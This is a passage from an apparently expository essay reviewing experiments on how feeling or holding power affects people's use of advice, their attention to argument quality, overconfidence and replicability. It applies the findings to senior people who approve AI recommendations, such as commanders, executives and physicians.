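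Tost and colleagues add a second mechanism, competitiveness. Expertise is a source of power, because people who need an expert's knowledge depend to some extent on the expert. They propose that a powerful person feels that unrequested advice from an expert threatens her standing, so she treats the exchange as a contest over who is right, becomes more confident in her own answer and dismisses the expert's.

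Their third experiment provides some support. After receiving advice from a top performer, powerful participants rated their competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7 and powerless ones at 4.32. After advice from an average performer, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.82, too close to count as different. But the ratings came from two quite general questions, about whether competing against an opponent would be enjoyable and whether keeping score matters in games. Participants also answered them after giving their final estimates, so some may have felt competitive because they had just overruled an expert.

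In the fourth experiment, Tost and colleagues tried to change the rivalry between participants and advisers. They asked 202 adults to write about having power, then told them that they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored top performers about as often as average ones (38.7% and 37.0% of cases). Those expecting to cooperate ignored average performers in 36% of cases but top performers in only 15.1%. The participants expecting to cooperate were also less confident when the adviser was a top performer.

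This suggests that changing the relationship between adviser and decision-maker can make powerful people more receptive to experts. It does not establish that power causes rivalry, because everyone in the experiment had written about having power. People who felt powerless, or neither powerful nor powerless, might have reacted to the prospect of competition in the same way. The experiment also lacked a group with no expectation of cooperating or competing, which would have shown how powerful people treat experts without either expectation.

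The rivalry explanation gives more specific predictions than the confidence explanation. Tost and colleagues suspect that the effect would disappear if a powerful person had asked for the advice, because asking affirms her position. They expect it to be stronger in people whose power comes from their expertise, and weaker in people who are secure in a position that others accept as legitimate. If rivalry is the cause, a chief physician, whose standing comes from medical knowledge, may resent a diagnostic AI more than a minister resents an AI that drafts policy options.

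The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about a commander who asks his staff for a list of targets. If powerful people discount advice out of confidence, he should still give the list too little weight, at least once he has a view of his own. If they discount it out of rivalry, he should have no particular reason to resist a list he requested. An AI may also be less of a rival than a human expert, since it cannot take his post, though a system that repeatedly outperforms him could still damage his reputation. Neither paper tested advice from a machine, so it remains open which prediction holds for AI advice.

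### When power might make people listen more

Power could also lead people to use more advice. Earlier research had found that powerful people concentrate on information that serves their goals. If their goal is to be accurate and advice would help, power should make them use more of it. See and colleagues called this reasoning "compelling" but predicted that power would reduce the use of advice, because more of the earlier work suggested that powerful people see little need for others' input. Tost and colleagues also allow that powerful people may seek out and use advice that clearly serves their goals.

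Guinote generalizes this idea, arguing that power makes people pursue whatever goal is foremost in their minds with more energy and less distraction. In one study, participants described either a working day or a day of leisure and then read information about both. Powerful participants shifted their attention more than powerless ones toward information that fitted the day they had described. Other research in the review found that powerful people often use rules of thumb, but less so when a task matters. Power also appears to help performance more when the stakes are high.

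If this is right, the experiments on advice may have tested powerful people when they were least likely to use it well. Almost nobody cares about guessing the value of coins in a jar, and a participant who feels powerful may see no reason to work at it. A commander deciding on a strike has a serious goal, and might study a useful warning more closely than a subordinate would. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, also found that people who see their power as a responsibility take more advice than those who see it as an opportunity.

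The experiments offer some evidence against the idea. Tost and colleagues paid people for accuracy, yet the powerful group in their first experiment ignored good advice about two-thirds of the time. In their last study, See and colleagues offered about half the participants a chance to win a $50 gift card if they were among the ten most accurate, and this made no detectable difference. But a dollar or a small chance of a gift card is a poor substitute for responsibility for other people's lives. Participants in most of the studies also couldn't tell how good the advice was, so even those determined to be accurate couldn't be sure that taking it would help. A better test would vary both the stakes and the quality of the advice, and let participants examine the reasons behind it.

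Guinote also notes that power can make people less accurate when they are overconfident or unmotivated, and that it does not improve performance on tasks they dislike. Checking dozens of routine AI recommendations a day may well be such a task. In another study from the review, people who felt powerful underestimated how long their coursework would take, because they focused on finishing it and neglected what might get in the way.

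The effect of power on checking may therefore depend on what the approver is trying to achieve. A chief executive who wants to know whether a risk assessment is sound may question it more sharply because she has power. If she mainly wants to launch the product on time, power could instead lead her to accept a favourable assessment quickly and resist an unfavourable one. The average weight she gives the advice might then look ordinary, even though she is judging the AI's answers by whether they suit her.

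## Power, overconfidence and attention to the quality of arguments

The advice experiments measured how far powerful people moved toward somebody else's estimate, but not whether they would notice a bad one. Persuasion researchers have come closer to an answer, because they give some people good reasons for a proposal and others poor ones, and compare their reactions.

### Bosses, employees and a mobile phone

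Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and three colleagues used this method in *The effects of message recipients' power before and after persuasion* (2007). Ohio State University's *When People Feel Powerful, They Ignore New Opinions, Study Finds* (2008) describes the procedure. College students believed they were taking part in two separate experiments. In the first, they played either a boss or an employee who took orders. In the second, they read an advertisement for a mobile phone and rated the phone. Half read strong arguments, such as that the phone recharged in five minutes, while the rest read weak ones, such as that it had a broad currency converter.

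Students who had played employees rated the phone differently depending on which arguments they had read. Students who had played bosses gave it similar ratings either way, and Petty concluded that they "obviously weren't paying attention". *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a review of this research, reports more cautiously that the quality of the arguments influenced the bosses less, but does not give the size of the difference.

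Suppose an attentive reader rates the phone 8 out of 10 after strong arguments and 4 after weak ones. An inattentive reader notices only that the advertisement praises the phone, and rates it 6 in both cases. Both readers average 6, but the gap between their two ratings is 4 points for the attentive reader and zero for the inattentive one. People can't respond to the quality of arguments they haven't taken in, so psychologists treat a small gap as a sign of little scrutiny.

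The gap is a much closer measure of discrimination than the weight on advice. The students who played bosses resemble Checker D, who lets more wrong outputs through without accepting more of the right ones. The experiment is therefore the most direct support so far for the claim that power makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

It still doesn't show that powerful people check badly. Like some of the advice experiments, it had no neutral group, so the employees may have read more carefully than usual while the bosses read normally. The students also had little reason to care about the phone.

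Attention to the quality of arguments has a more basic limit, which is that a strong argument can rest on a false premise. The claim that a building belongs to a military base is a strong argument for treating it as a target, and a commander could read it with full attention without learning that it came from a record years out of date. The phone experiment measured whether people noticed poor reasons. An approver who reads an AI's case closely will notice when the conclusion doesn't follow, but she has to look outside the document to find a false premise.

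### Power before and after reading

In a related experiment, Briñol and colleagues had students read the advertisement and write down their thoughts before making them feel powerful or powerless. The gap in phone ratings between strong and weak arguments was larger among the students made to feel powerful. Strong arguments were therefore less persuasive to students who felt powerful before reading, but more persuasive to those who felt powerful afterwards.

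The explanation is that power makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking at the time. Psychologists call this self-validation. If people feel powerful before reading a message, they trust their existing opinion and see less need to study the message. If they feel powerful after reading it, they trust their reaction to it and act on that reaction. People who feel powerless at that point doubt their reactions and use them less.

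A larger gap therefore does not always mean more scrutiny. In the reversed experiment, the students had finished reading before any of them felt powerful, so power could not have changed how carefully they read. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers ask people to list their thoughts and rate their confidence in them. If people have read more carefully, their thoughts follow the quality of the arguments more closely, whereas if they trust themselves more, only the confidence ratings change.

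In 2012, Briñol, Petty and Stavraki found the same pattern with job applications. Participants read a strong or weak CV and then recalled a time when they had power or lacked it. Those who recalled having power rated the strong candidate higher and the weak candidate lower than those who recalled lacking it.

The experiments varied how powerful people felt at a particular moment, which can differ from how much power they hold. A chief executive already holds power when an AI's recommendation arrives, but after ten years in the job she may not feel especially powerful as she reads it. The first order, in which people felt powerful before reading and then read less carefully, may therefore not describe her. She may feel her power most strongly an hour later, when everyone in a meeting turns to her for a decision. She would then be closer to the students who felt powerful after reading, and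 would act more firmly on the opinion she had already formed. That helps if she read the recommendation well, but not if she skimmed it and formed a hasty opinion.

Approval often has more than one step, so both effects can impair the approver's judgement. Suppose a commander reads an AI's list of targets, thinks it sound and is then reminded of his authority. A lawyer now objects to one building. Because the reminder came after the list but before the objection, the commander will probably trust his first impression more and examine the objection less. This prediction combines two separate results, but *Power and Persuasion* describes an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues that is consistent with it. Participants who played bosses kept their first, stereotyped judgements more often than those who played assistants, even after learning new facts about the people they were judging.

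Power can also make people hesitate. Durso, Briñol and Petty gave participants information about an employee who had behaved well, badly or both, made them feel powerful or powerless, and asked them to promote or fire the employee. When the information was all good or all bad, the powerful participants decided faster. When it was mixed, they decided more slowly and were more inclined to put the decision off. Power may therefore make an approver take her doubts more seriously when she has seen real reasons for and against a recommendation, but she won't have those doubts if the briefing left out the reasons against.

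### When people in charge read more closely

Powerful people can also scrutinise a message more than others. Min and Kim, whose work the review cites, found that when people were given the goal of processing information, the powerful processed it more thoroughly than the powerless. *Power and Persuasion* suggests that familiarity matters. A powerful manager who already knows a job candidate may rely on her existing opinion and skim the CV, but an unfamiliar candidate may remind her that the decision is her responsibility and make her study the CV more closely. If this also applies to AI, an approver might examine a new system's first recommendations closely and skim the later ones once she has made up her mind about it.

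Gandarillas Gutiérrez, Requero and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Organizational Responsibility in Attitudes toward Hiring Individuals with Disadvantages*, gave 80 employees of various organisations either five strong or five weak arguments for hiring people with disabilities. One of the strong arguments was that the employer could receive relief of up to 100% on social security contributions, while one of the weak ones was that employees with disabilities smoke less and so take fewer breaks. Participants rated the proposal from 1 to 9 and afterwards reported whether they had staff under them.

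| Staff under them | After strong arguments | After weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8.01 | 5.82 | 2.19 |
| No | 7.22 | 7.15 | 0.07 |

People in charge of others distinguished far more between strong and weak arguments than people who were not, the opposite of the pattern among students who played bosses. They also reported thinking harder about the proposal, but were no more confident in their thoughts. Most of the difference came from their harsher response to the weak arguments, which is what an organisation would want from somebody checking a recommendation.

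The study is too small to settle much. If half the participants read each version, the published averages imply that only about seven people with staff read the weak arguments. The averages for the strong arguments are inconsistent with each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. Gandarillas Gutiérrez and colleagues also couldn't assign people at random to manage others. Managers may have paid more attention because hiring is part of their job, or because employers promote people who read carefully. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that real managers will behave like students who have just played the role of a manager.

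It may also matter that the researchers asked about staff only at the end, so the managers had responsibility but nothing in the questionnaire reminded them of their power before they read. Gandarillas Gutiérrez and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which Petty, Harkins and Williams told students either that they alone would evaluate a proposal or that many others would too. Those who thought they were alone distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. A sole approver may likewise read more closely than each member of a large committee.

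### Overconfidence and calibration

If power reduces scrutiny by making people confident, it matters how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors, which *Overconfidence over the life span* (2017) illustrates with a student guessing a test result. Overestimation is believing the score is higher than it is. Overplacement is believing it ranks higher in the class than it does. Overprecision is being too sure that the guess is accurate, which can happen even when the guess is too low. Overprecision matters most for an approver, because somebody who is too sure of a judgement sees no reason to check it.

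Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten statements a 90% chance of being true and each of ten others a 10% chance. If she were well calibrated, about nine of the first group and one of the second would be true, but the actual numbers are six and three. A second analyst sorts the statements into the same two groups but gives each statement in the first group a 60% chance and each in the second a 30% chance. His calibration is perfect and hers is poor, although they are equally good at telling which statements are more likely to be true.

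Researchers often score such judgements with the Brier score. They count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, subtract the probability the person gave, square the difference and average the results. Lower scores are better. The first analyst scores 0.29 and the second 0.225. Someone who knew nothing and answered "50%" to everything would score 0.25, so the first analyst does worse than that person even though she knows something.

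In *Power and overconfident decision-making*, Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) tested whether power makes people overconfident. In three of their five experiments, participants recalled an experience of power. In the fourth, the researchers measured the power people had at work, and in the fifth, they assigned people to roles with high or low power. Power led to overconfident decisions that cost the powerful participants money. In one experiment, the researchers traced the effect to the feeling of power rather than to a better mood. See and colleagues had found that confidence explained part of the link between power and the use of advice.

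In the experiment on power at work, the effect disappeared when people's power was not at the front of their minds. Holding power was therefore not enough to make people overconfident. This supports the idea that a chief executive may judge differently when reading alone than when sitting at the head of the table. Petty drew a similar lesson from the phone experiments, advising employees to make their case in a lunch room, away from reminders of who is in charge. In many organisations, formally approving something also reminds people of their power.

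### National security officials

Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested how well people in office judge their own knowledge, which role-plays and memories of power cannot measure. The participants were 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, between 2015 and 2023. About 73% were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

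Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than if they had answered "50%" every time. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

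Officials were also overconfident when they expressed probabilities in words instead of numbers. Some chose from terms that American intelligence agencies use, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Officials were even more overconfident in forecasts than in judgements about the present, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. These were quick answers to a survey, and officials put more effort into real decisions. Friedman argues that the answers still matter, because first impressions influence later analysis and officials sometimes have no time to go beyond them.

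Friedman reports that the officials had reliable intuitions about which statements were more likely to be true. Like the first analyst in the example, they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too sure. Officials who expressed more certainty also tended to have worse Brier scores, but this does not show that they knew less, because the score penalises misplaced certainty.

Friedman also found that officials leaned toward believing whatever statement they had in front of them, which bears more directly on approval. He gave half of a group a statement and the other half its opposite. For instance, one half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Both cannot be true, so the average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, and the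 total exceeded 100% for 244 pairs.

An AI recommendation puts approvers in a similar position. A commander considering whether a building is a weapons store may find it easier to imagine how that could be true than how it could be false. Another commander, considering whether the same building is a clinic, may find it easier to imagine that it is a clinic. This bias in the threshold pushes toward over-reliance. The research on power and advice predicts the opposite error, at least when the commander has already formed a view. Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, when the tubes were for conventional rockets.

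Friedman's article doesn't compare officials by rank, so it cannot show whether more senior people are more overconfident. Officers in Canada, Europe and the United States normally complete a course of this kind around the time they become colonels, so the military participants were probably at similar points in their careers. Overconfidence did not differ significantly between military and civilian officials, or between men and women. Non-Americans were slightly less overconfident than Americans, perhaps because the survey was in English and Americans found it easier to engage with.

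When 775 people recruited online took a survey that one National War College class had taken, they were about as overconfident as the officials. This is a little evidence that holding office does not make people much more overconfident, although the officials' expertise could have cancelled such an effect.

### What two minutes of training changed

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, he showed 689 randomly chosen officials a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been and told them that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes on this briefing. Another 643 officials took the survey without it. The briefed group had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

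Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The briefed officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the other group. They had become better at recognising how little they knew, but there was hardly any sign that they had become better at telling true statements from false ones. Their average score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering "50%" to everything. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not tell whether the benefit would last beyond that day.

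### Being too sure and checking badly

People who are overconfident in their own estimates are not necessarily bad at checking other people's. The two analysts in the example were equally good at telling true statements from false ones, though only one was overconfident. In the reversed phone experiment, the more confident students responded more strongly to the quality of the arguments because they had already read the arguments.

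Overconfidence does harm when it stops people from using the ability they have. If the hospital manager who expects 400 emergency patients is far too sure of that number, she may dismiss an AI's forecast of 600, or accept one of 410, without asking what information the AI used. She might have found the fault in a bad forecast if she had looked for it. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, she fails at doubt and so never reaches verification.

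Suppose an approver sends an AI output for verification whenever she is less than 85% sure it is right. If her confidence were as badly calibrated as the officials', 43 of every 100 outputs she felt 90% sure about would be wrong, and she would approve them all unverified. If she learned that feeling 90% sure meant about a 60% chance of being right, she would send all 100 for verification. She would be no better at spotting the 43 wrong ones herself, but the verifier might catch them.

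The officials' figures would not carry over unchanged to an AI that is nearly always right. If 98% of the outputs that an approver feels 90% sure about are correct, she is underconfident, and a briefing that made her more cautious would mostly add unnecessary checks. To know whether an approver needs more doubt or less, an organisation would have to record how sure she was about each output and compare that with whether the output was correct.

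## Feeling powerful in an experiment and holding power in an organisation

Most of the evidence that power changes people's judgement comes from experiments in which participants spent a few minutes remembering or acting out a time when they were in charge. It applies to a commander or a chief physician only if the effects replicate and if remembering or acting out power affects people in the same way as holding it.

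### The replication record

About half of published findings in the social sciences replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, 2026), researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the one first reported. For 49.3% of the papers, the researchers again found a statistically significant result in the same direction. Other definitions of success gave rates between 29% and 75%. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, though some decline was expected because the researchers had chosen only positive results to repeat.

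The two papers on power and advice date from 2011 and 2012. Judging by their dates alone, a reader might give their main findings an even chance of replicating, and expect smaller effects. In the coin experiment by See and colleagues, the powerful and powerless groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in the weight they gave advice. If that difference shrank as much as the typical correlation did, to about 0.16, a new experiment would need roughly 600 people in each group, compared with about 85 in the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

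There is no well-known direct replication of either paper. Researchers have repeated experiments on other effects of power, and several of those attempts failed.

One study found that power reduces perspective taking, which means considering how a situation looks to somebody else. An approver who does this badly might not notice that an analyst has left a doubt unspoken. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding. Ebersole and colleagues made it in 2016 as part of Many Labs 3, which repeated earlier studies with students at different points in the semester, and they found no evidence of an effect.

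Another failed replication weakens the more hopeful result from Durso and colleagues, that power makes people hesitate over mixed evidence. According to FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, Boyce and colleagues reported it in 2023 in a collection of student projects. Mixed information had the expected effect on participants, but power did not change that effect in the way the original paper had reported. One student project can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to count on power to make an approver take her doubts seriously.

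Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that people who recalled having power were better at putting and darts, by 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations. In the most detailed replication, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the golf experiment with 73 students. The powerful group holed 4.25 putts out of eight and the control group 4.05. When another 70 students putted from twice the distance, the scores were 2.31 and 1.71, a larger gap but still not statistically significant. They then ran two online experiments in which people traced a drawing while seeing their movements inverted. Across all 603 participants, power improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with anything from a slight harm to an improvement of 0.22. Adding the original experiments raised the estimate to 0.19, so power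 may still help a little.

The first golf experiment also revealed a problem with the prime, because the powerful group wrote about having power but did not report feeling much more in charge than the control group. Two raters, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the written memories for power on a scale from 1 to 8. The powerful group's memories averaged 5.43 and the control group's 1.25, so the participants had clearly followed the instructions. But when participants rated how much they had felt in charge of the situation they described, the powerful group averaged 3.53 out of 5 and the control group 3.27, too close to count as different.

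This can't fully explain the weak result. Cusack and colleagues also compared the 20 members of the powerful group who felt most in charge with the 20 members of the control group who felt least in charge. Those in the powerful group still holed only slightly more putts (4.35 against 3.95), although a comparison of 40 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

### When the memory comes easily

Supporters of power priming have an explanation for such failures. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, propose that the prime works when people can easily remember having power. Someone who struggles to think of an example may conclude that she isn't very powerful.

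In the first experiment, 97 people recalled having or lacking power, rated their current confidence out of 7 and then rated how easy the memory had been to retrieve. Among those who found it easier than most (one standard deviation above average), recalling power raised confidence by 1.17 points compared with recalling powerlessness. Among those who found it harder than most, recalling power made no difference to confidence. In two further experiments, people said how quickly they would obey a landlord who wanted them to move out, and how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late. Recalling power made them more disobedient and more tolerant of speeding if the memory came easily, but tended to do the opposite if it did not.

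People who easily remember having power may differ in other ways, such as having more power at work. In a fourth experiment, Lammers and colleagues therefore varied the difficulty of recall by asking for either two examples or eight. They report that difficulty again weakened or reversed the effects of power.

In the landlord and speeding experiments, power had no significant effect on participants as a whole, or on those who found the memory about as easy to retrieve as the average participant did. The average participant found it fairly easy, rating the ease above 5 out of 7. If Lammers and colleagues are right, some effects that psychologists had presented as general occur mainly in people who retrieve the memory unusually easily. To explain a particular failed replication this way, researchers would also have to show that its participants found the task harder than the original participants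 did.

Lammers and colleagues suggest that people who often hold powerful positions may find memories of having power easy to retrieve. If so, a chief executive would respond more strongly than the average participant in an online survey, and the weak average effects would understate the risk for senior approvers.

### The papers Francesca Gino co-wrote

A direct replication of the advice experiments by Tost and colleagues would be especially useful because Francesca Gino was one of the three authors. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed Gino on administrative leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-written, because of concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The paper on power and advice is not among the four articles. Neither is *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), a paper by the same three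 authors on how a leader's feeling of power affects a team's communication and performance.

Six other researchers who had written papers with Gino then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in her papers came from. They asked 143 co-authors of 138 papers whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study. Both of her co-authors on the two power papers replied. The website's table lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the advice paper and all three in the paper on teams. The organisers publish the answers as received, without vetting them.

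Researchers normally help collect their own data, so these entries are not evidence of a problem with either paper. They also don't confirm that the data are sound.

Some parts of the argument about approvers depend more than others on the advice paper by Tost and colleagues. See and colleagues, who did not include Gino, also found that people who felt powerful gave advice less weight. But Tost and colleagues supplied the finding that powerful people ignore top performers about as often as average ones, and the evidence that they treat an expert as a rival. A reader who sets that paper aside until others have repeated its experiments would keep the weaker form of the basic finding that powerful people discount advice, but lose the best evidence that power makes people insensitive to an adviser's expertise.

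### Guessing what the researcher wants

An effect that replicates every time might still not be an effect of power. Participants sometimes work out what a study is about and behave as they think the researcher expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, give the example of two participants who face a decision related to power, one after writing about having power over someone and the other after writing about what he did yesterday. The first can probably guess the topic of the experiment and may act as she imagines a powerful person would, while the second's writing task gives him no such clue. That guess alone could make their decisions differ, and the difference would reappear each time the experiment was repeated.

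A participant in an advice experiment who has just described being the boss might reason that bosses trust their own judgement, and so keep her original estimate of the number of coins in a jar.

*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared priming, in which people recall having power, with giving them a small amount of real power. In the real-power version, one person in a group of seven distributed five lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh only watched. The instructions never mentioned power. In a preliminary test, those who distributed tickets felt about as powerful as people who recalled having power (5.24 and 5.08 out of 7). But when Khademi and colleagues asked what the study was about, 44% of participants in the priming version mentioned power or control, against 15% in the lottery version.

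In the main experiment, with more than 1,600 people, participants were also more likely to guess the hypothesis after priming than after the lottery task. Asking them how powerful they felt, as many researchers do to check that a prime has worked, made them more likely to guess it. People with power described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but power had no significant effect in two tasks where their choices determined how much money they received. Khademi and colleagues recommend that researchers measure choices with real consequences.

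Some of the evidence on advice meets that standard better than the rest. Participants lose nothing by rating their own confidence higher, so the finding that power raises confidence is quite vulnerable to demand effects. Tost and colleagues paid participants for accuracy in their experiments, which gave participants a reason to take good advice even if they thought a powerful person would refuse it, but only if they could tell it was good.

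The lottery study also gave people very little power. Each ticket carried a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so the most powerful person in the group controlled tickets worth about 50 cents in total. The finding that such power does not change risky choices is weak evidence about people who control budgets, careers or weapons. Sturm and Antonakis describe research by Bendahan and colleagues, who gave participants real control over other people's payments and found that power had corrupting effects, strongest in people with high testosterone. Real power can therefore change behaviour without anyone recalling a memory. But the researchers did not study advice, and misjudging advice is a different failing from taking money from others.

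### Minutes and years

A prime also lasts for minutes, while people hold office for years, so power could affect judgement more strongly than any experiment suggests. A chief executive whose staff have agreed with her for a decade may have become far surer of herself than somebody who spent five minutes writing about having power. But she may also have seen enough of her decisions go wrong to become less sure, and a single laboratory session is too short for that to happen.

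The feeling of power also comes and goes. Sturm and Antonakis mention a workaholic who may feel powerful in the office but powerless at home with a spouse who resents the long hours. Since Fast and colleagues found overconfidence only when people had their power in mind, a prime may imitate those moments fairly well but not the rest of a career.

### Who ends up with power

Studying people who already hold power avoids the problems of priming. But Sturm and Antonakis point out that certain kinds of people may seek power, so managers may have differed from their staff before they were promoted. If confident people apply for more promotions and do better at interviews, senior staff will be more confident than junior staff even if power has no effect. This could also explain the weak link between power and taking advice in the workplace survey by See and colleagues.

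Suppose a hospital finds that its chief physicians dismiss correct AI recommendations more often than other doctors do. Their current patients are in the same danger whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If the job made the chiefs dismissive, they would have checked better as deputies, and the hospital could gain by giving the final check to a deputy or by changing how much power comes with the job. If the hospital instead promotes doctors who are already dismissive, they would check just as badly at any rank, and the hospital needs to choose its approvers differently.

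Senior approvers can also have an advantage if organisations promote people who know more. Experiments that randomly assign people to feel powerful or powerless make the two groups equally expert on average. This isolates the effect of power, but it removes the greater knowledge that organisations hope to get from senior people. Promotion may depend only partly on knowledge, however. Sturm and Antonakis cite evidence that tall people and people who look like leaders gain power more easily.

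Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, examined whether people who take less advice have good reason to. They studied agency, a personality trait that includes asserting oneself, pursuing one's goals and believing in one's own competence. Their 793 participants, mostly students, rated how well adjectives such as "independent" and "self-reliant" described them, then estimated distances between European capitals. In two of the three studies, participants also estimated the weight of people in photographs. After each estimate, they saw the answer of an earlier participant of middling accuracy and could revise their own.

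Across the three studies, more agentic people gave the advice slightly less weight (r = −.11). They also made slightly smaller errors in their first estimates (r = −.09), so they needed help somewhat less. Both links are weak, and agency accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. In the third and largest study, which Schultze and colleagues registered in advance, agency had almost no overall link with taking advice. The agency scale included the adjective "intelligent", so it may partly have picked out people who knew they were good at such tasks.

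Agency differs from power, because a student who describes himself as self-reliant may never manage anyone. Still, Schultze and colleagues compare the two, suggesting that people who reach powerful positions may also be more competent, in which case their resistance to advice could be justified.

How much resistance greater accuracy justifies can be worked out. If the errors of the person and the adviser are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on advice is

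best weight = J² / (J² + A²)

where J is the typical size of the person's errors and A that of the adviser's. If the person's errors are 10% smaller than the adviser's, the best weight falls only from the 0.5 that suits two equally good estimates to about 0.45. Participants in the first study gave the advice an average weight of 0.22, which would be right for somebody whose errors were about half the size of the adviser's. So the small advantage of agentic people can justify taking a little less advice than their peers, but it doesn't justify how little advice most people took, whether they were agentic or not.

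An accurate first estimate also helps an approver notice when the AI is wrong. If the hospital manager's estimates are usually within 50 patients of the truth, an AI forecast that is 200 higher than hers is probably wrong. If she is often off by 200 herself, she can infer very little from the same gap. A senior person with expertise could therefore give an AI's advice less weight than her colleagues do and still be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

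The same reluctance can come from vanity. Schultze and colleagues cite a study by Kausel and colleagues in which narcissistic people also took less advice, although narcissism was largely unrelated to the accuracy of their first estimates. A narcissistic manager who is often wrong by 200 might dismiss the forecast as firmly as the expert would, even when the forecast is right.

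## How powerful, senior and expert people use AI advice

All participants in the experiments on power and advice believed the estimates came from other people. A commander who reads a ranked list of targets on Maven knows software produced it, and may treat it differently from advice given by staff. Only a little research connects power with attitudes to AI. More research covers experts and executives, whose experience and rank are easily confused with power.

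### Feeling powerful and accepting an AI doctor

Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, ran three experiments with people recruited through a Chinese online platform. In the first, 229 participants wrote about what they would be like as the owner of a company or as an employee. They then imagined going to hospital for skin cancer screening and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (an AI doctor) to 8 (a human doctor). The owner group averaged 4.89 and the employee group 5.89, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The middle of the scale is 4.5, so even the owner group leaned slightly toward the human doctor.

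This experiment had no neutral group, so playing an employee may have put people off the AI while playing a boss had no effect. To address this, Ren and Hu's second experiment compared a high-power group with a neutral one. They told 600 people that either an AI doctor or a human called Dr. Zhang would screen them. The high-power half read a version that used the respectful Chinese word for "you" and promised to "provide service for you". The neutral half read the same information in plainer language.

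| Doctor | Respectful wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.59 | 6.13 |
| Human | 7.45 | 7.53 |

The respectful wording raised ratings of the AI doctor, on a scale from 1 to 9, and left ratings of the human doctor unchanged. But power was probably not the reason. People who read the respectful version rated their own power only slightly higher (3.68 against 3.46, p = .052), and in standard deviations this difference was smaller than the one in their ratings of the AI. Courtesy may have helped the AI directly, since people expect a machine to be cold and may be more pleasantly surprised by polite text about an AI than about a human doctor.

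In the third experiment, Ren and Hu again compared bosses with employees, asking 365 people whether they would accept an AI dating consultant or an AI financial adviser. For dating, average acceptance was 6.01 out of 9 among bosses and 5.11 among employees. For finance, the averages were 6.06 and 6.02. Ren and Hu argue that people resist AI mostly because it makes them uneasy, and that those who feel powerful rely less on such feelings. By their account, choosing an investment involves little feeling, so power makes no difference there. The results fit this explanation, but Ren and Hu inferred the role of feelings from the difference between the two services and did not measure it.

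Most of what senior people approve is more like the financial case than the dating one. Credit decisions, risk assessments and ranked lists of munitions are supposed to rest on analysis, and on that kind of task, feeling powerful made no difference to whether people accepted the AI.

Ren and Hu never showed participants a wrong diagnosis or a bad investment plan, so they measured how readily people accept AI advice, not how well they check it. If the result applies to approvers at all, it suggests that power lowers the threshold for accepting advice, making Checker A a little more like the trusting Checker C. They also warn that people who grow comfortable with AI may scrutinise it less.

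### Why power might work differently with a machine

Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of those from the experiments with human advisers, in which people who felt powerful were harder to influence. Tost and colleagues propose that powerful people feel rivalry with their advisers, and one explanation for the difference is that a machine does not provoke this feeling.

However, the difference may depend on whether people had already formed an opinion, rather than whether the adviser was a machine. Participants in the advice experiments wrote down an estimate before they received advice, and power made them more confident in it. Ren and Hu's participants had a suspicious mole but no diagnosis of their own. Perhaps powerful people would welcome a human adviser as readily as an AI if they had not yet made up their minds.

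Using a service also differs from taking advice. Someone who feels like a boss may be happy for an AI to screen her skin because she sees it as a tool for getting a job done, but an adviser who contradicts her is telling her that she got the job wrong. A chief executive could therefore be enthusiastic about buying an AI system and dismissive when it disagrees with her.

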